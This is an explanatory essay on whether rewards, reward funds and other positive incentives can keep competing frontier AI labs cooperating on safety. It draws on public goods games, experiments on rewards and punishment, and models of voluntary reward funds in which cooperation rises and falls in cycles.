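# Do positive incentives sustain cooperation on AI safety among competing labs?

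## Why labs may underinvest in safety, and what positive incentives could change

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the current limit of capability. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power. They also spend money on safety, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, getting them to do what their developers intend, and keeping criminals from using them. Some of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing for it, including rival labs. Economists call something a public good if it benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they paid for it. Taking the benefit without contributing is called free riding, and a group of free riders usually ends up with less of the good than they would all like.

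Governments can respond with rules and fines. A positive incentive is a benefit that somebody gives a lab for doing safety work, which may be money, compute (the processing power that trains and runs models), knowledge, recognition or legal protection. Such a benefit only makes a difference where the lab would otherwise underinvest, so it matters which safety work a lab can profit from and which it gives away.

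### Safety work that leaks and safety work that pays

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations) applies this definition to AI. A published method for aligning a model (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intended) fits well, since the lab that wrote the paper can still use the method after a rival reads about it. So does a shared evaluation, a test that any lab can run on its own model. The chips and researchers behind the method are ordinary private goods. A method that its owner keeps secret falls in between, because many labs could use it at once but are shut out for a while.

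Labs may underinvest in safety even when a disaster at one would harm them all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out the stakes of all three, yet each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. In the baseline, racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research. The 75 percent is an input taken from someone else's scenario, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates. In the model, making every lab put a quarter of its compute into safety lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent, because the prize for arriving first remains. Paying for safety research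 is therefore different from paying for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

Other safety work benefits the company that does it. For example, a company saves money and avoids embarrassment when its chatbot stops inventing refund policies. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI provider selling access to several competing firms, and finds that competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on the safety of their own versions than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider's safety training helps all these firms, but the provider may spend too little on it because its fees don't capture the whole gain. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

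The line between the two kinds of work is blurry. Blomquist and colleagues class monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms as work that a lab can separate from capability research, and reliability improvements as work that also makes the product better. A funder that rewards "safety" without distinguishing between the two may well pay for reliability work that the lab had already budgeted for. The case for outside money is stronger for exploratory research, because its costs come early and its insights spill over to everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that such research is likely to be undersupplied.

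### Four labs and a common pool

Economists study free riding with the public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pool that is multiplied by some factor and divided equally among them. *Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games* explains that the factor must be smaller than the number of players, or no one would be tempted to hold back.

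In a simple example, four labs each start with 20 units and choose how much to contribute to a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among them. Each unit contributed becomes 1.6, of which 0.4 returns to the lab that gave it. A lab therefore ends with 20, minus its own contribution, plus 0.4 times the total contributed by all four labs.

| Other labs contributing all 20 units | This lab contributes 20 | This lab contributes nothing |
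|---|---|---|
| Three | 32 | 44 |
| Two | 24 | 36 |
| One | 16 | 28 |
| None | 8 | 20 |

Contributing costs the lab 12 units in every row. If all four reason this way, each ends with 20 when each could have had 32. (Experimenters use the same proportions: each unit costs its giver 0.6 and brings the others 1.2, the two-to-one ratio at which 192 students played in groups of four in 2009, according to *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*.)

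The table also shows that a reward of slightly more than 0.6 per unit contributed, or 12 for a full contribution, makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do.

The temptation to free ride is probably stronger for competing companies than it is in this example. A lone free rider ends with 44 units while its three rivals have 24 each, and in a race, that lead may matter more than the number of units earned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

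### When the benefit needs everyone

In another version of this game, the labs still hold 20 units each and still get 32 each if all contribute, but the pool pays nothing unless all four contribute in full. A security standard that fails if any one member falls short works roughly this way. If the other three contribute, a lab gets 32 by contributing and 20 by staying out, so it contributes. If even one stays out, a lab that contributes loses its 20 units. This is a coordination game, in which cooperating is each player's best choice if enough others cooperate and a bad choice otherwise.

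A lab holds back here because it doubts the others will contribute. Contributing makes sense only if the lab puts the chance that all three others will contribute above 62.5 percent (20 divided by 32). If it treats their decisions as independent and equally likely, it has to put each lab's chance of contributing at about 86 percent, which is a lot of trust to place in rivals. If the pool needed only three contributors, free riding would return, because a lab that expected the other three to contribute would keep its 20 units and collect anyway.

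*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a Prisoner's Dilemma (the two-player relative of the public goods game) and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt, a coordination game. This is a sensible first classification, but the game real labs play may also depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, the firms pace themselves and racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels, either pattern can hold, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

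The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) depend on risk in the same way. In any single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, so there is no dilemma. But risk accumulates over the race. Across all rounds, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, which falls below 59 once the risk passes about 13 percent. Two labs that put the risk at 5 percent and 30 percent could therefore disagree about whether they would both do better by being safe.

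### The argument of 2019

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three OpenAI researchers (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), was an early statement of safety as a problem of this type. It begins with customers, liability law and regulation, which make most companies careful but are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is. Harms often fall on third parties, and a large enough harm could exceed what any company can pay. Regulators know less than developers do, and developers can move abroad.

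Competition makes this underinvestment worse. When one company cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. They all end up in about the same relative positions as before, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues called this a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work. OpenAI's plain-language version of the argument, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), explained that companies can do this while still competing.

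They reduced the choice to one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the other company cooperates. A company should cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it exploits the other's cooperation, and *d* when neither cooperates. Cooperation gets easier as trust (*p*) rises, as *a* and *b* rise, and as *c* and *d* fall. In the all-or-nothing pool, with *p* now the chance that all three rivals contribute, *a* is 32, *b* is 0 and both *c* and *d* are 20, which gives the 62.5 percent. In the ordinary pool no value of *p* is high enough, and something has to change the payoffs.

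For that purpose they listed four kinds of incentive. Social incentives are praise and criticism. Economic incentives can come from governments, philanthropists, industry or consumers. The legal incentives they listed are bans backed by penalties, so they are not positive incentives, although the law can also reward labs that meet a standard by protecting them. Domain-specific incentives are specific to AI, and their example is early access to the newest generation of computing power.

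Askell and colleagues offer reasoning and precedents but no data on AI labs. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they concede that it may not. One precedent suggests that rewards alone may not be enough. The American nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator backs the nuclear body with sanctions.

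### Who pays for the reward

| Payer | What the lab receives | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A rival lab | A peer reward: help or knowledge given at the rival's own cost | The payer strengthens a competitor |
| A pooled fund | A share of a reward fund that only cooperators can draw on | Members may stop paying in |
| A government | Grants, subsidised compute, legal protection | It may pay for work already planned |
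| A philanthropist | Grants or prizes | The money lasts as long as the donor's interest |
| The public | Reputation, and with it customers and recruits | Outsiders can't easily tell safe from unsafe |

The first two rows have a problem that mostly doesn't affect the others. Suppose that in the ordinary pool, lab A offers lab B 13 units to contribute its 20. B accepts, since contributing costs it 12. The contribution brings A only 8 units, so A loses 5 on the deal, while labs C and D gain 8 each without paying anything. A, C and D together gain 24 units from a 13-unit reward, but none of them gains enough to justify paying for it alone.

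Even if C and D each put their full 20 units into the pool, they are second-order free riders, because they contribute to the public good but leave others to pay for the rewards that support it. A reward scheme run by the labs is itself a public good. If the labs split the cost three ways, each would pay 4.33 units for a benefit of 8, but each would gain more if the other two paid.

There are ways around this. A reward may be worth much more to the receiver than the giver loses by providing it, as with a safety tool that already exists. The giver may also benefit from being seen to give. Anonymous giving reduces the incentive to reward, according to *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*.

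### Three tests, and what would count as oscillation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of leading developers' voluntary safety measures. A pledge, a launch event and a first payment are easy to observe, but judging whether an incentive sustained cooperation requires answering three further questions.

1. Did cooperation rise? The comparison is with what the labs would have done anyway. The difference is the incentive's additionality, the safety work that would not have happened without it.
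2. Did it hold while the incentive ran? A jump in the first months that fades while the money still flows fails here.
3. Did it survive the end of the incentive, or a stronger temptation to defect? A close rival's sudden lead is the obvious temptation.

The answer to the third question, whether cooperation lasts after the reward ends, differs between the two games. In the ordinary pool, a lab that loses its 12-unit reward has the same incentives as before and should stop contributing. In the all-or-nothing pool, a temporary payment can get all four labs to contribute. Each then has its own reason to continue, as long as the labs trust each other to stay and cooperating is worth more than going it alone. If going it alone came to be worth 40 units instead of 20, the labs would leave.

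Cooperation may also oscillate, meaning that an identifiable mechanism makes it rise and fall repeatedly. For example, members of a reward fund might stop paying when cooperation looks secure and start again after it collapses. Showing oscillation would require tracking one measure, such as the share of compute a lab devotes to safety, at regular intervals through at least two rises and two falls, with evidence of what caused each turn. A single broken promise would be only a lapse. The vicious cycle of trust that Askell and colleagues describe, in which one company's doubts increase another's, would appear as a steady decline.

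Speed is a poor measure for this purpose. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leading firm races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. An outsider tracking only the firm's speed would see an abrupt change, even though its strategy stayed the same.

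## Laboratory experiments with rewards in public goods games

In the four-lab example, an outsider could make full contributions worthwhile by paying each lab a little over 12 units. The labs could also reward each other, but a lab that cares only about its own payoff has no obvious reason to do so. Researchers have tested whether people reward each other anyway by giving groups of volunteers, mostly students, real money, a common pool and a way to reward or punish one another over many rounds.

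### Rewards between partners who stay together

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, reported one of the most favourable results for rewards. They divided 192 people into 48 groups of four. Each player received 20 units a round and could contribute to a pool that paid out as in the four-lab example. The groups stayed together for 50 rounds, without being told how many there would be. Players interacted only by computer, but could recognise their three partners from one round to the next.

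Sixteen groups played only this game. In the other 32, every round had a second stage in which players could respond to each partner separately. Of these, ten groups could punish, eleven could reward, and eleven could do either. A reward cost the giver 4 units and gave the receiver 12, according to *Carrots without Bite* (Stoop, van Soest and Vyrastekova, 2011), a later experiment that came to the opposite conclusion.

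In the plain game, contributions fell between the first round and the last (p = 0.028; chance alone would produce a change this large about 3 times in 100). They rose in the groups that could reward (p = 0.036) and in those that could both reward and punish (p = 0.033). In the groups that could only punish, contributions stayed high and did not change significantly. As the game went on, players rewarded more and punished less.

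Rand and colleagues found that the reward and punishment groups earned about the same share of their maximum possible earnings in the second half of the game (p = 0.67), and both earned a larger share than groups that had neither option. In actual units, the reward groups earned more than the punishment groups (p = 0.001). This is partly due to the design, since a reward costs the giver 4 units and gives the recipient 12, while a punishment reduces the earnings of both players.

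These rewards were large compared with the gains from the pool. If all four players reward each other every round, each pays 12 units and receives 36, a gain of 24, while full contributions by everyone add only 12 units per player. A free rider saves 12 units by contributing nothing, but loses 24 if two partners stop rewarding him. Even if he saves 8 by no longer rewarding them, he is 4 units worse off. Players who valued this exchange therefore had good reason to keep contributing, provided their partners would stop rewarding a free rider.

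Adding punishment to rewards didn't raise contributions further. Among the eleven groups with both options, contributions were higher where players were more likely to reward partners who gave at least the group average (p < 0.001). The tendency to punish low contributors was not detectably related to contributions (p = 0.69). The link between rewarding and contributions is a correlation, and generous people may simply contribute more and reward more.

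### Rewards that fade or miss their target

Sefton, Shupp and Walker published a less encouraging result in 2007. Their groups of four played ten rounds, and each reward cost the giver exactly what the receiver gained. Players learned that someone had rewarded them but not who. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* reports that these rewards raised cooperation only temporarily. The same paper describes a 2008 experiment by Vyrastekova and van Soest, also with anonymous givers, in which rewards worked only if they were worth more to the receiver than they cost the giver. Even then, cooperation decayed over time, according to Stoop and colleagues.

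A pure transfer gives players little reason to keep rewarding. If two people give each other 4 units, both end up where they started, whereas in Rand and colleagues' game both gain 8 units. The only selfish reason to make a transfer is to influence what the receiver contributes later, so players are tempted to leave the rewarding to others, which is known as second-order free riding. Anonymity increases this temptation because the receiver can't reward the giver in return.

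This suggests that rewards should work when they create value and partners can recognise each other. Stoop and colleagues provided both conditions, and cooperation still didn't improve. Their game resembled fishing in a shared lake, where each extra hour one person fishes lowers the return on everyone's effort. Groups of five did best if each member put in 6 units of effort, while purely selfish players would put in 10. The groups played 15 rounds without rewards and then 15 with them. In every reward stage, each player received 12 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 3 points to another player if given away. Players had fixed labels and could see what each of the others had done.

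Players gave away half to two-thirds of their tokens from the beginning, and more as the game went on. But fishing effort stayed close to the selfish level. In the first round with rewards, players sent slightly fewer tokens to people who overfished. By the second round this had disappeared, and the number of tokens a player had received from another predicted how many they sent back. Almost half of these trading partnerships lasted at least 10 of the 15 rounds. The players had found a profitable exchange and didn't want to jeopardize it by withholding tokens from people who overfished.

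Stoop and colleagues then reshuffled the labels every round, so that players could no longer tell who was who. Players sent about half as many tokens. Some put in exactly the same effort every round, apparently so that their trading partners could recognise them. Overfishing was slightly lower than with fixed labels, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.105).

Stoop and colleagues attribute rewards' success in disciplining free riders in Rand and colleagues' game, and their failure in the lake game, to how players could distribute them. In Rand and colleagues' game, a player decided separately whether to reward each partner, so a player could collect the full 36 units only if all three partners chose to give rewards. In the lake game, a player could exchange all 12 tokens with one reliable partner and still overfish at everyone else's expense. The explanation is plausible,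 but neither experiment varied this feature by itself, and the games also differed in length and in the kind of dilemma.

Rewards can also encourage harmful contributions. In *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, 132 people in 33 groups played a version of the game in which contributing left the group poorer. Players contributed an average of 7.2 units when they could reward each other, 10.8 when they could both reward and punish, and 3.9 when they could do neither, although groups varied widely. Groups with rewards still earned more overall, because the gains from rewarding exceeded the losses from contributing. Similarly, if labs reward each other for what looks like safety work but achieves little, they may get more of it and be satisfied with the result.

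### A compulsory fund

In *Endogenous rewards promote cooperation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave players no choice about whether to pay for rewards. After each round, 20 percent of every player's income went into a common fund. Each player then divided an equal share of the fund among the other three. Players couldn't keep any of that share, so rewarding a good contributor cost them no more than rewarding a bad one. Each unit of tax became one unit of reward, with no outside money.

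Some groups of four played ten rounds of the plain game and then ten with the fund. Others played in the reverse order. Average contributions out of 20 were as follows.

| Order of play | Without the fund | With the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Plain game first | 9.3 | 14.4 |
| Fund first | 6.6 | 10.7 |

Both differences are significant (p = 0.008). Contributions drifted upwards with the fund and downwards without it. Yang and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with voluntary one-for-one transfers, fewer people gave rewards as cooperation spread, and contributions then fell.

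They explain their result mainly by conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others do. About half of their players behaved this way, while about 12 percent were consistent contributors and about 12 percent were consistent free riders. In the plain game, a player who contributes 5 units more than the average of the other three earns 5 units less than they do on average that round. A conditional cooperator who notices the gap cuts back. Under the fund, players gave the most to whoever had contributed the most. Each extra unit contributed above the others' average earned about 0.7 units in rewards. High contributors therefore earned only slightly less than the group average, a difference that could be due to chance, and no longer had much reason to cut back.

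In *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game*, Dong, Zhang and Tao (2016) studied rewards and punishments that an institution hands out, and found that people on average didn't react to either. Self-interest and the behaviour of other players were enough to explain how contributions changed. Such incentives can still reduce free riding, perhaps because they change the payoffs and a few people's response then spreads through the group.

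### Which differences between the designs matter

The experiment in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) helps to separate the explanations. In it, 200 people in Strasbourg played 30 rounds of the four-player pool game, with an incentive in the first 15 rounds only. In the groups with monetary rewards, players could spend 0.25 tokens to give another player 1 token. Players saw everyone's contributions in each round, but without labels, so nobody could build a reputation or return a favour. Contributions in these groups still rose from 12.0 tokens in the first five rounds to 13.6 in rounds 11 to 15, while in groups without an incentive they fell from 9.9 to 5.1.

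| Experiment | Could players trace who rewarded them? | Units received per unit given | What happened to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues | Yes | 3 | Rose over 50 rounds |
| Sefton, Shupp and Walker | No | 1 | Rose temporarily |
| Vyrastekova and van Soest | No | 1 or 3 | Improved only at 3, then decayed |
| Stoop and colleagues | Yes | 3 | Did not improve |
| Yang and colleagues | No | 1, from a compulsory fund | Rose |
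| Lefebvre and Stenger | No | 4 | Rose while rewards were available |

The value a reward creates seems to matter most. No voluntary scheme in the table sustained cooperation when rewards were one-for-one transfers. Creating value isn't enough on its own, as the lake game shows, and a compulsory fund can make up for rewards that create none.

Results on traceability, meaning whether players can recognise each other, are more mixed. Players who recognise each other can reward a contributor and expect something in return, but they can also settle into private exchanges and ignore the common pool. Players in Lefebvre and Stenger's experiment contributed more even though they couldn't recognise anyone.

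The evidence that a known end undermines rewards is weaker. Rand and colleagues kept the game's length secret, which in theory helps because players always have possible future rounds to consider. But Lefebvre and Stenger's players knew from the start when the rewards and the game would end, and the rewards still worked. In a small extra treatment with 20 people, they left the end of the game uncertain, and contributions were lower than in the other reward treatments. A known end does seem to matter in the final rounds, when contributions typically drop.

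### The average effect, and how far to trust it

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results, 33 of them on rewards, from 76 papers. It measured effects with *d*, the difference in average cooperation between people with and without an incentive, divided by the typical spread between people or groups.

| | Rewards | Punishments |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.51 | 0.70 |
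| Single-round games | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Repeated games | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Incentive costs the giver something | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Incentive is free to give | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The overall gap between the effects of rewards and punishments could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and it almost disappears in repeated games. Rewards have no significant effect in single-round games, which makes sense if they work mainly by leading people to expect more rewards later.

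Balliet and colleagues suggest that costly incentives work better because paying for them shows concern for the group, but only eight of the results they combined involved costly rewards. Rewards also appeared much more effective in the United States (0.88) than in the Netherlands (0.16), but every Dutch reward study on their list used a single round and rewards that were free to give, so the difference may have little to do with nationality. Balliet and colleagues found almost no difference between rewards from an authority and rewards from other players. That comparison is shaky because their table lists Rand and colleagues' rewards as coming from an authority, when the players gave them to each other.

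An average may also not show that a rise was temporary. In the analysis, Sefton, Shupp and Walker's experiment has an effect of 0.87, with uncertainty ranging from slightly below zero to 1.83.

Free riders can use punishment against cooperators, a drawback that rewards don't have. Rand and colleagues note that this is common in Greece and Oman, and the studies from those countries that Balliet and colleagues list show no benefit from punishment. The average effect of punishment in Russia was also about zero.

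### Taking the reward away

Lefebvre and Stenger tested four incentives: monetary rewards, fines, approval points and disapproval points. The points had no effect on earnings. After 15 rounds, they removed the incentives, and the groups played another 15 rounds without them. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

| Incentive in rounds 1–15 | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
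| None | 7.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Monetary reward | 12.8 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Approval points | 15.1 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| Fine | 15.1 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| Disapproval points | 12.9 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

Approval alone raised contributions as much as fines did, and more than monetary rewards did. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to motivate labs through recognition, although the players could see exactly what they were approving of.

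The group averages don't support Lefebvre and Stenger's claim, in their abstract, that rewards had much stronger persistent effects than sanctions. Groups that had faced fines contributed the most in the last five rounds, and by then the groups that had received monetary rewards no longer differed significantly from those that had never had an incentive. Lefebvre and Stenger base the claim on individual behaviour. People who had received many rewards contributed more afterwards, while those who had received many punishments contributed less. This is probably partly because generous people attract rewards and stay generous. But among high contributors, the link between rewards and later contributions remained after Lefebvre and Stenger allowed for earlier contributions, so gratitude may have played a part.

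The persistence may partly be due to participants treating the rule change in round 16 as the start of a new game. In that round, the reward groups contributed about as much as the groups without incentives had at the start of the game, and their contributions then declined in much the same way. Lefebvre and Stenger acknowledge that their design can't rule out this explanation.

In Yang and colleagues' groups that began with the fund and then lost it, contributions fell by about one unit a round after the loss, roughly twice as fast as in groups that started with the plain game. Contributions averaged 11.5 units in the last five rounds with the fund, 9.1 in the first five without it and 4.0 in the next five.

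Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger (2022), in *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, added a period before the incentive to compare the same people before, during and after it. Average contributions rose from 5.4 to 10.8 with approval points, then fell to 6.8 afterward. With fines, they rose from 5.4 to 14.8, then fell to 7.6. A message recommending full contributions had a smaller effect, which on average vanished once the message stopped. None of the differences between the periods before and after the incentive was significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers found lasting effects after adjusting for the general decline in contributions over time, but they had no group without an incentive to check that adjustment against. They also cite a 2014 experiment by Bruttel and Friehe in which cooperation fell below the level of the control groups once monetary incentives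 ended.

These results fit the prediction that contributions to an ordinary pool fall back once the payment stops. Contributions should not fall back in the same way in a coordination game. Lefebvre and Stenger describe two experiments with a game close to the all-or-nothing pool, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. Brandts and Cooper (2006) found that reducing the incentives had little effect on later behaviour, but Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007) found that effort returned to its earlier level. A temporary reward can therefore leave a group cooperating, but not reliably, even in a coordination game.

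### From volunteers to labs

Frontier labs resemble in some respects the groups in which rewards worked best. There are few of them, they know each other by name, and they expect to keep dealing with each other. They can also give rewards that create value, such as access to a test they have already built for dangerous capabilities.

The lake game suggests that such exchanges might do little for safety. Two labs that benefit from sharing research may keep doing so regardless of how much either spends on safety. Cutting off a careless partner would protect everyone, but only the lab that ended the exchange would lose its benefits. The arrangement in Rand and colleagues' experiment is more promising because players needed every partner's goodwill to get the full benefits. A group of labs could imitate it by requiring every member's approval for access to shared tools, if they were willing to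 exclude someone.

They would also need to know who deserved exclusion. The players in these experiments saw exact contributions after every round. A lab can read a rival's papers and public commitments, but it can't easily see how many of the rival's researchers work on safety or how much compute they get. Rewards would therefore tend to go to visible work, and labs would have a reason to do more of it even if other work was more useful.

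Competition makes giving rewards a bigger sacrifice than it appears in experiments. A player who pays 4 units to give a partner 12 loses only those 4 units, and keeps the rest of his earnings however much his partner has. A lab in a race that did the same would also have to consider that its rival had gained 16 units on it. If both labs give equally, the gap closes, but a lab that gives first can't be sure its rival will do the same.

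The problem is even worse if one lab might win outright. Rewards restrain free riding because players want to receive more of them later. A lab that expects to take a decisive lead soon has less to lose if its rivals withhold rewards, much like a player in the last few rounds of a game.

The stakes in these experiments also stayed constant. Players received the same 20 units in every round, so the temptation to hold back never increased. A reward of 12 units that covers the whole cost of cooperating would cover only half if that cost doubled. None of the experiments in which researchers removed a reward tested whether cooperation would survive a larger temptation.

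Rewards between labs therefore look most useful for routine work that others can check, such as sharing evaluations or reporting incidents. They look least useful for persuading a leading lab to slow down, because the lab would give up a lot, its rivals would benefit immediately and there may not be another round. These are judgements by analogy. The participants were individuals, who earned about 20 to 26 euros in the Strasbourg experiments, and companies that answer to investors may behave differently.

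Yang and colleagues' fund avoids several of these problems because no member has to decide whether to pay for rewards. But the experimenters could collect 20 percent of everyone's income. Labs would have to pay into such a fund voluntarily unless a government required it or they bound themselves by contract.

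## Voluntary reward funds and why cooperation can cycle

Theorists have also studied reward funds that rely on voluntary payments. In several of their models, cooperation rises, collapses and rises again. The rewards encourage cooperation, but many of those who cooperate take rewards without paying into the fund, so it runs out of money just when cooperation looks secure.

### Copying whatever earns more

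These models use replicator dynamics, a rule under which strategies that earn more than average become more common and strategies that earn less become rarer. If *x* is the share of players using a strategy, *P* is what that strategy earns and *A* is the average earnings of all players, then

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (*P* − *A*).

Suppose half the players use a strategy that earns 1.05 and the other half use one that earns 0.95. The average is 1.00, so the better strategy's share starts growing at 2.5 percentage points per unit of time (0.5 × 0.05).

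*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) describes behaviour that leads to this equation. Now and then a player compares earnings with another player picked at random. If the other player earns more, the first copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Players don't predict what others will do next. They also can't copy a strategy that has died out, so it returns only if someone happens to try it.

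### Defectors, cooperators and rewarders

The reward-fund model in Sasaki and Uchida (2013), *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, has three strategies. A defector contributes nothing. A cooperator contributes to the public good but not to the reward fund, and is therefore a second-order free rider. A rewarder contributes to both. Players meet in random groups of *n*, play once and split up, so nobody can build a reputation.

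Contributing to the public good costs *c*. A rewarder also pays *c′* into the fund, which grows by a factor *r′*. Everyone in the group who contributed to the public good, whether cooperator or rewarder, then gets an equal share of the fund. The public good is worth 1 to each player if at least *k* players contribute, and 1 − *p* if fewer do, so *p* is the cost of falling short. If *B* stands for whichever of these values applies, *m* for the number of contributors and *i* for the number of rewarders among them, the payoffs are:

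- defector: *B*
- cooperator: *B* − *c* + *c′r′i*/*m*
- rewarder: *B* − *c* + *c′r′i*/*m* − *c′*

Sasaki and Uchida's numerical examples use groups of five, with *c* = *c′* = 0.1 and *r′* = 2.5. The table adds the assumptions that three contributors are enough and that a shortfall causes a loss of 0.2.

| Everyone in the group is a | Each earns | One player switches to | The switcher earns |
|---|---|---|---|
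| Defector | 0.80 | Rewarder | 0.85 |
| Rewarder | 1.05 | Cooperator | 1.10 |
| Cooperator | 0.90 | Defector | 1.00 |

Among four defectors, a lone rewarder puts 0.1 into the fund and gets 0.25 back, because no one else qualifies for a share. This net gain of 0.15 exceeds the 0.1 the rewarder contributes to the public good. The rewarder can't produce the public good alone, but still earns 0.05 more than a defector, so other players copy the strategy.

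Once everyone is a rewarder, a player who stops paying into the fund but still contributes to the public good saves 0.1. The fund shrinks by 0.25, but this player loses only a fifth of that, or 0.05, and so ends up 0.05 better off. Cooperators therefore spread and the fund empties. Without rewards, contributing to the public good costs 0.1 and brings nothing extra, because the other four contributions are already enough. Defectors then return, which restores the conditions that favoured the first rewarder.

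A defector can't take over directly from rewarders. A defector in a group with four rewarders earns 1.00, less than the 1.05 each player earns when all five are rewarders. Cooperators first have to drain the fund. They don't harm the public good themselves, but they remove its protection against defectors.

The fund is a small public goods game among the contributors. A payment of 0.1 grows to 0.25 and is split equally among the *m* contributors. With one or two contributors, the payer gets back at least 0.125, so paying is profitable. With three or more, the payer gets back 0.083 or less and would do better to let someone else pay. So people have a selfish reason to support the fund only when there are few contributors.

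With these costs, cooperation cycles only if the fund's growth factor is between two and five. Rewarders can't spread among defectors unless the fund more than doubles what they put in. If it multiplied payments by more than five, a payer would profit even in a full group of contributors, and the fund wouldn't empty. A fund with a growth factor of 1, which only redistributes money, would never get started. This agrees with the experiments, in which voluntary one-for-one rewards failed to sustain cooperation.

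In *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds*, Sasaki and Unemi (2011) had already found the same cycle in a standard public goods game, where every contribution adds to the pool and there is no threshold. Sasaki and Uchida note that Hauert's *Replicator dynamics of reward & reputation in public goods games* (2010) found similar oscillations in a more complicated model that included reputation. So the pattern doesn't depend on one way of modeling the public good.

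When a shortfall causes no loss, Sasaki and Uchida find that the population moves in closed loops, and the size of the swings depends on where it started. When a shortfall causes a small loss and three contributors are needed, the population can instead approach one particular loop, called a limit cycle, and keep repeating it.

### When cooperation outlives the fund

The cycle breaks if a cooperator has a good enough reason to stay once the rewards are gone. Suppose all five players must contribute. In a group of five cooperators, each earns 0.90. One who defects saves 0.1 but causes a shortfall, and earns 1 − *p*. Staying is better if

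0.90 > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.1.

Above that value, full cooperation is stable without rewards. Sasaki and Uchida show that the population reaches it from any mixed starting point. Rewarders replace defectors, and cooperators then replace rewarders. The fund collapses as before, but nothing replaces the cooperators.

Full cooperation would also be stable without a fund, but it is hard to reach. If a shortfall costs 0.5, a cooperator does better than a defector only when the chance that the other four players all contribute is above 20 percent. With players drawn at random, this requires about 67 percent of the population to be contributing already. Below that share, cooperation dies out. A lone rewarder doesn't need that many contributors, because the fund pays a profit even when the public good fails.

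Players can fund this temporary reward themselves, without outside money. Each contributes out of self-interest and then stops. This second-order free riding does no lasting damage because the remaining cooperation can sustain itself.

If only some of the five players need to contribute, each player's contribution is less often decisive. If three must contribute, a player's contribution makes a difference only when exactly two of the other four contribute, which happens at most 37.5 percent of the time. The loss from a shortfall must then exceed about 0.27 for cooperation to survive without rewards. In the table it was 0.2, which is why the cycle continued. If four must contribute, the loss must exceed about 0.24.

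Even above these levels, cooperation is only partial. If three contributors are needed and the loss from a shortfall is 0.5, the population settles with about 76 percent contributing. The rest free ride because the others are usually enough. Cooperation is easier to start under this rule, though, since it spreads on its own once about 24 percent contribute. When everyone is needed, that threshold rises to 67 percent, but cooperation is more complete once it starts.

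Whether a safety fund could be temporary therefore depends on the kind of safety work it supports. A standard that protects nobody unless every lab follows it might survive the end of the fund, if labs agree that failure would be damaging. Publication of safety research might not, because three labs' papers are still useful when the fourth publishes nothing. Laboratory experiments on temporary incentives in coordination games have had mixed results, which is a reason for caution.

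### Rewards that start cooperation and then disappear

Hilbe and Sigmund (2010), in *Incentives and opportunism*, reach a similar conclusion for a game in which players can also punish. Players meet in random pairs, and one, the donor, can give up 1 point so that the other, the recipient, gains 4. The recipient can then give up 2 points to add 2 to the donor's score for helping, or to subtract 2 for refusing. The model varies how often donors know in advance how the recipient is likely to respond.

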